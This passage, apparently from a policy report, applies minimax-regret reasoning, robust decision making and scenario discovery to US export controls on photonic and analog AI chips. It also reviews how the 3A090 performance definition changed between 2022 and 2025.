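Acting now has the lowest maximum regret, at 10. Adding the surprise that no control can stop does not change this. The regrets in that outcome are 10 for acting now, 0 for waiting and 1 for preparing, and none exceeds the maximum regret that option already had.

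The economist Charles Manski has long argued for minimax regret in public policy. The rule judges a choice by how far it can fall short of the best one, as he explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). In medicine, a planner who follows maximin ignores the data from a trial of two treatments, regardless of the results. With minimax regret and a balanced trial, the planner uses the data and chooses, roughly, the treatment with the better average result. Public bodies have used the rule, often calling it "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid applied it each year to decide which network projects to start. Researchers also use regret to score policies across many simulated futures, as in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026).

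The minimax-regret rule uses no probability, but under standard conditions its choice also has the lowest expected cost for a particular "least favourable" probability, as Lim and Park (2026) describe in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. In the running example, that probability is 30%, at which perfect foresight is worth most to the regulator, with a value of 7. Suppose the regulator can broaden the controls for part of the new hardware and prepare for the rest, with costs in proportion. If it broadens them for two-thirds, its regret is also 7 in both outcomes, and no other split has a smaller maximum regret. A regulator who considers 30% absurdly high has a reason to distrust the rule's answer.

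### How fast a prepared control must be

Preparing does badly in the regret table because 20 units of harm occur before the prepared control takes effect. If we call that harm *h*, preparing leads to a total loss of 11 + *h* when a surprise comes, and its regret is 1 + *h*. Preparing therefore has the smallest maximum regret if *h* is below 9, so halving the harm from 20 to 10 is not quite enough.

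More generally, a regulator using this rule should prepare if the cost of preparing plus the harm from delay is less than the cost of broadening, provided that waiting has the largest regret. The narrow control on photonic processors considered earlier costs 2, so the regulator should impose it now unless the harm from delay is below 1. The control on older lithography equipment costs 40, so the regulator should prepare, because the maximum regret is 21 for preparing, 40 for acting now and 60 for waiting.

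The November 2026 rule on remote access and the Dutch controls on immersion machines suggest that most of the delay is the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Having a rule already drafted shortens only part of that time.

A regulator who prepares under this rule also accepts a higher worst-case cost. If *h* is 8, preparing has a maximum regret of 9, compared with 10 for acting now, but its worst-case cost is 19, compared with 10 for acting now. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that minimising regret can protect less against the worst case than planning for the predicted case. A government that regards uncontrolled frontier AI as a catastrophe may not want to give up protection against it for savings in quiet years.

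### Forecasts and changes of plan

Forecasts are worth much more when judged by regret than by expected cost. The panel of engineers from the previous section raises an alarm for 80% of coming surprises and in 10% of cases where none is coming. At a 5% chance of a surprise, its warning was worth only 0.17 to a regulator that can prepare. That regulator could plan to act after an alarm and prepare otherwise. If a surprise is coming, the panel misses it 20% of the time, and the average regret is 0.2 × 21 = 4.2. If none is coming, the average regret is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The plan's largest average regret is 4.2, less than half that of acting now regardless. At a 5% chance of a surprise, its expected cost is about 2.5, almost the same as always preparing.

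This plan is attractive, but it still depends on two probabilities, the panel's error rates. The regulator may also abandon it. If the panel stays silent, a surprise is less likely but still possible, so a regulator that uses no probabilities has the same regret table as before. If it applies the rule again from scratch, it will act now instead of preparing as planned.

Lim and Park show that such reversals occur in many realistic settings. In their example, a drug agency publishes an approval rule and then, after seeing the trial data, rejects a drug that satisfies it. They propose choosing a plan that the decision maker will still want to follow after each possible result. This requires an estimate of how often each result will occur, but not of the underlying danger. The hardware regulator would have to judge how often the panel will raise an alarm, which may be easier than judging how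 likely a surprise is.

Learning can also make a minimax-regret policy too rigid. In an investment problem in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026), such a policy adapts to the trend in the early data and then fails to adjust when the trend changes. Photonic computing could go through a similar change in trend, with decades of slow progress and then a sudden improvement.

### A fourth choice that changes the answer

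The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious.

If the harm from delay is 8, preparing costs 1 without a surprise and 19 with one, and it has the smallest maximum regret. An official then proposes a crash programme to develop photonic processors domestically. The programme would cost 30 if the technology fails but only 4 if it succeeds, because the government would then recover most of the money. It has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of a surprise is above 77%, so almost nobody would choose it.

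| Choice | Cost without a surprise | Cost with a surprise | Largest regret with three choices | Largest regret with four choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 90 | 96 |
| Prepare | 1 | 19 | 9 | 15 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 4 | – | 30 |

Adding the programme to the list lowers the best possible cost in a surprise from 10 to 4. This raises the regret of preparing to 15, so acting now becomes the better choice under the regret rule, even though the costs of preparing and acting now have not changed and the regulator still rejects the programme.

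Anderson and Zachary prove that this weakness is general. Any choice that has the lowest cost in some outcome can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option. For example, waiting becomes that choice if an industry group proposes a trade deal with China that would gain 90 without a surprise and cost 101 with one. The largest regrets are then 100 for acting now, 91 for preparing, 91 for the deal and 90 for waiting. Companies that would gain or lose from a control have an incentive to propose such options. A different regret formula would not solve the problem, because Anderson and Zachary also show that, with at least three choices, any continuous regret-based rule that ignores irrelevant options amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

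The result also depends on how officials group their decisions. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner considers two identical projects. Approving either project costs 3 in the first outcome and nothing in the second, while rejecting it costs nothing in the first and 4 in the second. The planner approves both projects when judging them separately, but only one when judging them together. Officials could likewise reach different conclusions about photonic and analog processors depending on whether they review them together or separately.

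Manski replies that a rule should be judged by its effect on welfare, and that breaking Chernoff's condition does not lead to a plainly bad choice. When minimax regret gives a unique answer, no other option is at least as good in every outcome and better in some. Both answers in the table pass this test, so it does not help a regulator choose between them, nor does it protect against a lobbyist who adds the fourth row to change the answer.

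A more practical reply is to fix the list of choices openly before anyone calculates regrets. Officials then need to examine only proposed additions that would be the cheapest option in at least one outcome, because only those can change the existing regrets. They would need to review the crash programme, for example, but could skip a more expensive version of an existing control.

Another reply is to measure each choice against the median cost in each outcome instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary note that this makes manipulation harder, because one extreme option cannot move the median far. But it only partly solves the problem. With three choices, preparing has a median regret of zero only because it is in the middle in both outcomes. When the crash programme is added, preparing ties with acting now at 4.5.

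The choice with the least worst regret depends as much on the list of outcomes as on the list of choices. Suppose the harm from delay is 20, as it was originally, and we add an outcome with no surprise in which early broadening provokes retaliation, for a loss of 30. Acting now then has a largest regret of 30, so the rule favours preparing, which has a largest regret of 21. This result is the same whether retaliation is likely or nearly impossible. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises least worst regret for ignoring such differences in probability and considers the evidence for using it weak. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a few equally arbitrary scenarios.

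For hardware controls, the regret table is therefore more useful for examining options than for choosing between them. It shows that acting now wastes at most 10, that preparing fails if the control is slow, and that waiting relies on there being no surprise. Officials can check each point without agreeing on a probability.

### Speed limits for a risky technology

The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies worst-case reasoning to AI. It models a developer that irreversibly scales up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The developer learns about the danger both by scaling and as time passes, and it always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains disproportionately from success or bears only part of the harm.

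The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or caps, but does not know what the developer will learn or exactly how much the developer likes risk. It wants the best guaranteed result across these possibilities, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. The regulator caps the developer at the pace it would scale the technology if it ran the project itself with its own information, and revises the cap as it learns. The developer may go more slowly without penalty.

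The proof has two parts. First, the developer might have no private information, and then the regulator can do no better than by running the project itself. No policy can therefore guarantee a better result than that. Second, the speed limit always does at least as well. A developer either scales up to the cap, as the regulator would have done, or holds back. It holds back only because it has learned something discouraging or wants to keep the technology small in case bad news arrives. Since the developer likes risk more than society does, any reason strong enough to slow it down would also justify slowing down for society's sake.

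A second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales. It shows that the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never later finds a replacement that is sometimes better and never worse. Any other policy with the guarantee must set the same cap and let the developer reach it without a net penalty. If its taxes fall as the developer approaches the cap, the developer has an incentive to continue to the cap. The regulator would later want to flatten those taxes so that the developer could stop early after bad news.

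An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows that the loss under a simple tax on research has no upper limit, whereas a hard cap contains it. The loss arises when the developer first learns nothing, and then each stage without a disaster makes it just optimistic enough to continue, even though society would stop given the same information.

Under these theorems, the regulator still calculates the cap from an estimated probability that the technology is harmful, and the developer starts with the same estimate. The guarantee covers only what the developer might learn and want. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

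### Commitments made before the facts are known

In two papers, the economist Li Gan studies what a regulator can promise before it knows how well AI safety research works. In his model, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among research on more capable AI, safety research and customers. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of humans permanently losing control of AI. These figures and those that follow are scenario values based largely on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

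*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that must fix constant shares of computing power before it knows which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The shares must not deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or delay any milestone by more than 12 months. Regret is the extra risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with the best shares for the true description. If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free at the end, the minimax-regret rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and the rest to customers.

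The largest regret, 5.9 points, occurs when safety work also speeds up capability research, which changes how much safety work fits within the regulator's budget. In the ten descriptions without this side effect, regret never exceeds 0.28 points at any budget Gan tested. Learning whether the side effect exists would cut the largest regret to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

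A choice can have low regret and still carry a high risk. The same shares leave a 58% risk of catastrophe in the baseline case, and more than 99% if the danger continues after the period ends. Regret is zero in the second case only because no other permitted shares do better. Likewise, if no control could stop the surprise, the hardware regulator has zero regret from waiting, even though the harm is 100.

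*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two promises, to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the final AI system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve that risk almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, and the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

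That is a minimum, because the laboratory must also develop the AI. Gan shows that if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level, it works to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original development path. Computing power quadruples in that year, so each stage of the path needs an eighth of the laboratory's total computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear from the model whether the laboratory can keep both promises.

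### From developers to hardware

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could apply to American or allied makers of new hardware. Exported processors are hard to retrieve, which fits the assumption that scaling is irreversible. A regulator could cap the total computing power of photonic processors sold abroad, raise or lower the planned cap in response to test results, and impose no other burden on sales below it. The January 2026 rule already caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau, but it bases that cap on US sales rather than evidence about danger.

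The result does not extend to a rival state. The proof assumes that the developer and society agree about which outcomes are good and differ only in how much they gain or lose. A Chinese laboratory may welcome an outcome that an American regulator considers harmful, so the laboratory's decision to hold back or press ahead is weak evidence of what the regulator should want.

Gan's method of looking for a bound carries over more easily. A regulator that wants to avoid burdening industry until a surprise begins, and still keep its largest regret below 10, must hold the harm from delay below 9. To do that, it needs an upper bound on how fast the new hardware can do harm. If the harm could grow by 1 unit a month, the lead time, including the time to notice the surprise, must be under nine months, and if it could grow by 3 units a month, under three months. Without such a bound, the regulator cannot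 guarantee that preparing will be enough.

Gan's numbers do not apply to hardware controls. The model assumes that the laboratory obeys the regulator and that its computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the rule. It also represents the rival as a 12-month deadline, which a hardware surprise could shorten. If new processors let the rival catch up in six months instead of 12, the regulator would have 24 months instead of 30, and the minimum productivity of safety research would rise from 0.57 to about 0.72 of the assumed level. That is above the 0.69 at which the year of safety research would have worked under the original deadline.

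## Testing policies against many possible futures

A regret table depends on which outcomes officials put in it, and the running example has only two. Real hardware surprises could differ in when they come, how fast the hardware spreads and whether allies help control it. Robust decision making (RDM) tests each policy over many simulated futures to find which ones it fails in, before anyone assigns them probabilities.

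The method grew out of arguments in the 1980s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, about combat simulations that nobody could trust to predict a war. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the next one hundred years* (2003). In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert still describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

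### From framing the problem to revising the policy

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents RDM as a repeating cycle. Officials and analysts first frame the problem by listing the uncertainties they cannot control, the policy levers they can use, the relationships that connect these to results, and the measures of success. A computer model usually represents the relationships.

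The analysts then run every policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, where a future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. They use the model to work out what would follow under each set of assumptions, without having to predict which future will happen. They score each run either against a fixed target, such as a maximum loss, or by its regret.

The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for the few conditions under which a policy fails. Officials compare the policies' weaknesses, revise a policy to address its own, and repeat the analysis. They can also look for evidence against their conclusion. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, RAND researchers tested policies in 1,611 futures and concluded that combining the two was often the most robust choice. They then used an algorithm to search for other futures that would contradict this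 conclusion and found none.

For scenario discovery, analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM treats each future as a point in a space with one dimension per uncertainty, and starts with a box around all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the points, off each side of the box, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures inside. Then it repeats this with the smaller box. The method is called patient because it cuts thin slices, which limits the damage from any one bad cut. PRIM can also put slices back if that helps, or set aside the points in a finished box and look for a second group of failures among the rest.

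The result is a series of boxes, from large ones that contain many successes to small ones that contain almost only failures. An analyst chooses among them using three criteria, which Lempert (2016) calls coverage, density and interpretability. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures in the box that are failures. A box is interpretable if two or three conditions are enough to describe it. Shrinking a box usually raises its density but lowers its coverage.

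### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) tested the approach on a problem where serious damage begins at an unknown point. A village beside a clear lake benefits from development that adds phosphorus to the water, but above some concentration the lake turns cloudy, perhaps irreversibly. The villagers must decide how much pollution to allow.

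In *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise that rebuilds the model, the lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus each year and receives a natural inflow of about 0.1, plus the village's pollution. Once the concentration passes the threshold, the lake recycles a further 0.25 a year. Each unit of pollution brings the village a benefit of 1, and each year with a cloudy lake brings a loss of 10. The threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the villagers' best estimate is about 0.8. They can learn little about it from their measurements until the lake is already close to it.

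A strategy consists of a starting level of pollution, a limit on how much it can rise each year, and a safety margin below the estimated threshold. If the villagers fully trust their estimate, the best strategy starts at 0.31. The concentration would then reach about 0.44 after one year. If the true threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy before the villagers have time to learn they were wrong.

In *Lab 4*'s version, the "optimal" strategy then does worse than a very cautious one by about 293. If the threshold is 0.9, the cautious strategy does worse by only about 8. If these were the only two possibilities, a threshold of 0.9 would have to be about 37 times as likely as the other before the "optimal" strategy did better on average. The ratio is only illustrative, because the exercise does not fully reproduce the original results and takes the cautious strategy's settings from a graph.

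Lempert and Collins compared the optimal strategy with a precautionary approach and with strategies that were robust under three definitions: giving up some performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. The three definitions led to similar strategies. They argue that robust strategies capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings.

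They also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. The villagers can adjust their pollution in small steps, but a hardware regulator who can only act now or wait has no intermediate options to test with RDM. The method is more useful if the regulator can also prepare or adopt a narrower control.

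### Climate policy in 100 models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, from July 2026, compares emissions paths across 100 models, whereas the lake study varied one threshold within a single model. The researchers built the 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the emissions path with the highest expected welfare. They then ran all 100 paths in all 100 models and scored the 10,000 results by regret.

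The minimax-regret path, the one with the smallest maximum regret, reaches net-zero emissions in 2050. The path that maximises average welfare, with every model treated as equally likely, gets there nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and is at most 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

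In these models, emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. But the result does not depend only on the worst case, because the path with the lowest average regret is almost the same until 2050.

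The study is weaker on the cost of cutting emissions. Its two versions of that cost come from the same economic model and differ only in whether net removal of carbon from the air becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. If fast cuts would cost more than that model estimates, the study understates the regret from cutting too fast. A study of hardware controls could make the same mistake by including many models of the harm from uncontrolled AI but only one of the cost to industry. The study also fixes its climate paths from the start, so a government in it cannot learn and change course, even though being able to do so is much of the point of preparing.

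### An exercise for hardware controls

A similar study of hardware controls could start from the uncertainties below. This is a study design with illustrative ranges, and its results are not findings about real hardware.

| Uncertainty | Range to test | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the surprise | Year 1 to year 10, or never | Whether preparations are finished in time |
| Share of frontier work the hardware can do | 10–100% | Total harm without a control |
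| Time until the hardware has fully spread | 6–60 months | How fast the harm builds up |
| Equipment needed to make it | Old domestic machines to advanced foreign ones | How much harm a control can prevent |
| Time for foreign suppliers to replace American ones | 8 months to 10 years | How long a control works and how lasting its costs are |
| Allied cooperation | At once, after two years, or never | How many suppliers the control reaches |
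| Lead time | 2–20 months | Harm before a prepared control takes effect |

The eight months come from the rise in foreign equipment sales after earlier US controls, and the two years come from the Dutch delay over immersion machines. The four policies to test are to act now, to wait, to prepare, and to prepare with a trigger, meaning an indicator level at which the planned control starts. For each policy, analysts should report its total cost, its regret, its cost if no surprise comes, and the part of its cost that repeal would not recover. Five values for each uncertainty give 78,125 futures, and testing all four policies in each future takes 312,500 runs. A laptop could do this quickly if the cost formulas were as simple as those in the running example.

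A small version with two uncertainties shows what the output might look like. Suppose that a surprise occurs in every future and officials notice it at once. The harm grows steadily until it reaches 100 after *T* months, when the hardware has fully spread. A prepared control stops further harm after a lead time of *L* months. As long as *L* is shorter than *T*, preparing costs

1 + 10 + 100 × *L*/*T*

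With a lead time of 12 months and a spread of 60, the harm is 20 and the total is 31, as in the running example. If *L* is at least as long as *T*, the control comes too late to prevent any harm, and the total for preparing is 101 or more. We count a policy as failing if its total exceeds 50, half the loss from an uncontrolled surprise.

Ten lead times (2, 4, and so on up to 20 months) and ten spreading times (6, 12, and so on up to 60 months) give 100 futures. Preparing fails in 41 of them. Cutting away one lead time or one spreading time at each step, PRIM produces boxes such as these:

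| Lead time | Time to full spread | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 100 | 41 | 41% | 100% |
| 4 months or more | 48 months or less | 72 | 41 | 57% | 100% |
| 4 months or more | 36 months or less | 54 | 38 | 70% | 93% |
| 8 months or more | 30 months or less | 35 | 32 | 91% | 78% |
| 10 months or more | 30 months or less | 30 | 29 | 97% | 71% |

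An analyst might choose the fourth box and report that preparing usually fails if the lead time is at least eight months and the hardware spreads fully within two and a half years. That rule is easy to remember, but it misses nine failures because the sides of PRIM's boxes are parallel to the axes and the true boundary is diagonal. Preparing fails whenever the lead time is more than 39% of the time to full spread, so PRIM could capture every failure with a single condition if the analyst added that ratio as a variable.

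The next step is to change the policy or the assumptions and run the futures again.

| Policy | Failures in 100 futures with a surprise |
|---|---|
| Wait | 100 |
| Prepare, but officials take a year to notice the surprise | 85 |
| Prepare, and officials notice at once | 41 |
| Prepare, with a trigger that starts the control six months before the surprise | 20 |
| Act now | 0 |

A year's delay in noticing the hardware more than doubles the failures, and a year is the low end of Harithas's estimate of that delay for major Chinese advances. With that delay, preparing fails even with a two-month lead time if the hardware spreads within 30 months. This suggests that a regulator should spend on monitoring before trying to issue a drafted rule weeks sooner. The trigger halves the failures, but a false alarm would raise the cost of a decade without a surprise from 1 to 11. Acting now never fails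 in this example, partly because the control is assumed to be perfect and partly because every future tested contains a surprise.

Officials can ask which probabilities would change their choice. Suppose preparing costs 31 if a surprise is slow and 101 if it is fast, meaning it spreads before any prepared control can work. If the chance of a surprise is 20%, acting now has a lower expected cost than preparing once more than about 21% of surprises are fast. If the chance is 5%, acting now never has the lowest expected cost, even if every surprise is fast, but waiting has a lower expected cost than preparing when more than about 71% of surprises are fast. Two officials who disagree about the share of fast surprises can still agree on a policy if both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold.

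### Proposals for national security and AI

In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, Popper (2022) proposes building American security planning around these methods. He argues that model-based prediction fails when planners need it most, because there are many options, the systems are complex and nobody can put good probabilities on the uncertainties.

Popper also describes habits that make such planning difficult in large organisations. Junior analysts know how weak some of their evidence is, but their doubts disappear as summaries move up to senior officials. The armed services negotiate the Department of Defense's planning scenarios, and once they agree, nobody wants to reopen the argument. Offices set up to think about the long term are often eliminated in the next reorganisation. The hardware exercise would face the same problems. For example, if agencies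 had to bargain over the range of spreading times, they might keep the agreed range long after a new prototype had made it obsolete.

For AI, the most developed attempt is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They criticise governments for ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the highest-ranked ones. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. A hardware surprise with a 0.5% chance each year is far above that likelihood cutoff, but most of its risk over ten years lies beyond the two-year horizon.

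Mengesha and colleagues instead collected scenarios for four kinds of AI crisis: concentration of power, loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each kind, they looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose. For each scenario, they then rated what a government would need to be able to do, whether it could act in time, how well its actions would work and what side effects they would have.

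In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis. Mobilisation met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployed AI system did best, at 32%. In the great majority of cases, the government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared in advance. This partly supports preparing for AI crises in general, but the pilot did not examine hardware controls.

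The pilot's evidence is thin, as Mengesha and colleagues stress. They had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. The pilot also relies on judgment instead of the simulation that a full RDM study would run. Other writers have proposed simulating AI developers, regulators and the public as interacting software agents, but these proposals are still outlines.

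### Ranges, models and rival measures

Analysts using RDM postpone the argument about probabilities, but they implicitly assume some when they choose which futures to test. If the analyst in the hardware exercise extends the spreading times to 120 months, in the same steps of six, the number of futures doubles while the number of failures stays the same. Preparing then fails in about 20% of futures instead of 41%, although nothing about the policy or the technology has changed. Neither figure is the probability that preparing will fail. Mengesha and colleagues note a similar problem in real planning, where 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which biased the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

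It is better for analysts to report the boundary at which a policy fails than the share of futures in which it fails. Preparing fails when the lead time is more than 39% of the spreading time, whichever range the analyst picks. Ranges that are too narrow can still leave out a failure, so analysts should make them wide and invite critics to suggest futures outside them. Analysts can test a future without believing it is likely.

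A second weakness is that the results can be no better than the model. RDM tests the assumptions that analysts have thought to vary, but a factor left out of the model is absent from every future tested. Using several models helps only if they do not all share the same gap. The climate models do share one, on the cost of cutting emissions. Popper warns that as predictive models grow, fewer people understand them and their starting assumptions become hard to see. The same could happen with a large RDM model.

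Hardware analysts also have less history to check their model against. The RAND study of carbon taxes kept only futures that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but no hardware surprise has happened yet. Analysts could at least require a model to reproduce the late control on immersion lithography, including the machines Chinese firms bought before it took effect. They should also start with a simple model. In the exercise with two uncertainties, a line of algebra gives the boundary. Thousands of simulation runs are worthwhile only when several factors interact, for instance when slow allies lengthen the lead time and also give foreign suppliers time to replace American ones.

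"Robust" has several meanings, and they can favour different policies. Suppose one simulated future in ten contains a surprise, the costs are those originally used in the running example, and a policy does well enough if its regret is at most 5. Waiting and preparing then each pass in 90% of futures, while acting now passes in only 10%. If the limit is raised to 10, acting now passes in every future and the other two stay at 90%. *Lab 4* describes as arbitrary the limit of 12 that Lempert and Collins used in the lake study.

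Different measures often agree, as defenders of RDM can point out. The three definitions picked similar strategies for the lake, and the climate paths with the lowest maximum and lowest average regret barely differed before 2050. But villagers and climate planners can choose from many strategies that differ only slightly. The hardware regulator has a few very different ones, so a small change in the measure can move the choice from one extreme to the other. Officials should therefore decide, before they see the results, what loss they could accept, and then check whether a slightly different limit would have changed their choice.

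## Cheap preparation: broad definitions, drafted rules and monitoring mandates

So far, preparing has meant paying 1 now to be able to broaden the controls quickly later. In practice, a regulator could spend that money on rewriting legal definitions, drafting rules, hiring engineers or funding research, which differ in cost and in how many months they save. US chip rules already contain several examples of such preparation, including a definition that covered photonic and analog chips for about a year.

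### An option on an option

A regulator that waits already has a real option, because it can pay 10 for a control later or decide not to. Preparation is a smaller, earlier payment that improves this option by bringing the control sooner and giving officials time to target it better. In finance, an option to obtain another option is called a compound option, and it is attractive because the holder can stop after each payment. In 95% of cases in the running example, a prepared regulator loses only the first payment of 1.

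In the first calculation, with a 5% chance of a surprise, waiting costs 5 on average. Preparation reduces the average loss from a surprise to 1.5, so it beats waiting only if it costs less than 3.5. At the assumed price of 1, preparing leaves the regulator 2.5 better off on average.

This limit depends on the chance of a surprise. It peaks at 7 when that chance is 10%. Above 10%, the best alternative is to act now rather than wait, and the limit falls, reaching zero at a chance of one in three. The limit also depends on how much harm a late control can prevent. If a late control could still prevent half the harm, as in the lithography variant, the limit at a 5% chance would be only 1.5.

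The same method gives the value of speed. At 5%, avoiding one unit of harm before the control takes effect is worth 0.05. Suppose broadening the controls costs $1 billion and harm builds up by 1 unit a month. Saving a month is then worth about $5 million, and all the preparation together is worth at most $350 million over the ten years. Time savings add up only across steps that happen one after another. Finishing a draft in March saves no time if the allies whose support it needs do not agree until September.

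### Commit, pilot or wait

Companies considering AI face a similar three-way choice. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot or wait one period. Deploying brings income at once, but the firm sinks its money into a system that captures only part of the next period's technical progress. A firm that waits sees the new technology first and deploys only if doing so would be profitable. A pilot brings no income, but it makes the firm better at using whatever technology arrives, and the firm can still decide not to deploy.

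In one illustrative case, the firm expects the technology to improve from 1 to 1.8, and a system installed today would capture a fifth of the gain. The pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and deploying at once is worth −0.098. The pilot's value is net of its cost of 0.12, so the firm should prefer it to waiting at any cost up to 0.223. If the system could capture four-fifths of the gain, deploying at once would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

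Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, as in the earlier option models, and here it also makes a pilot more valuable. It does not change the value of deploying now, which in this model depends only on average progress.

Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI, and the model's numbers are not estimates from data, but two of its lessons apply to hardware controls. The first is that a pilot is worth running only if what the firm learns remains useful after the technology changes. Similarly, a draft rule written for one company's photonic chip is of little use if a different design succeeds. The second is that early commitment is more attractive if it adapts to later progress, which for a regulator means a definition that also covers hardware nobody has built yet. The main difference is that the firm in the model risks only profits by waiting, whereas a regulator risks harm that it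 cannot undo.

### A definition that once covered photonic chips

A performance-based definition controls a chip for what it can do, regardless of its maker or name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote such a definition for AI chips in October 2022, under the classification number 3A090. It covered chips that could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips and score at least 4,800 for computing performance. The score, a forerunner of TPP, was trillions of operations per second multiplied by bits per operation.

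One paragraph dealt with analog units. An analog signal has no fixed number of bits, so the bureau multiplied the number of analog operations by 8. An analog chip therefore reached the performance threshold at 600 trillion operations per second. A technical note listed examples of units that counted, including those that used photonics, memristors (devices that store a value as electrical resistance) or spikes. If a chip combined digital and analog units, the exporter had to add their scores.

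A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this text. The new entry covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain scores. It omits the analog paragraph and the list that mentioned photonics.

The phrase was still there in February 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security restated the whole entry in a correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to Morrison Foerster, the main changes of November 2026 concern data centres, export destinations and what chip factories must presume about the chips they make. An exporter of photonic chips would still need to check the definition against the latest regulations.

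| | October 2022 | October 2023 and February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in scope | Chips with digital or analog units, including photonic and spiking ones | Chips with at least one digital processing unit |
| Bits per analog operation | 8 | No rule |
| Main threshold | Score of 4,800 and data transfer of 600 gigabytes per second | Score of 4,800 |
| Lower threshold | None | Score of 1,600, if performance per square millimetre is high enough |

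The bureau said the rewrite was meant to simplify the rules. It had received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rules. One commenter wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand them, and that other companies would either break them unknowingly or give up legitimate sales to be safe. Another pointed out that the bureau had not defined "operations", the basis of the calculation. The bureau denied that the rules were so hard to understand but worked with a technical advisory committee on a simpler formula. Its explanation does not imply that officials had judged analog chips harmless.

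### What the change means for photonic and analog chips

Under the later wording, a chip that computes only with light or analog signals appears to fall outside the entry, however fast it is. The status of most real designs is less clear because they also contain digital electronics, and the formula adds up performance over "all processing units" on the chip without the word "digital". A broad reading would include the chip's photonic operations in the total if it had even one digital processing unit, while a narrow reading would count only the digital units.

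A company might avoid the broad reading by putting the digital electronics on a separate chip. Lightmatter's processor already has separate control chips, so its status could depend on whether officials treat the whole package as one integrated circuit. The formula also needs a number of bits for each operation. Officials could use the precision of the digital numbers that enter the photonic core, but the text no longer specifies what number to use for analog signals.

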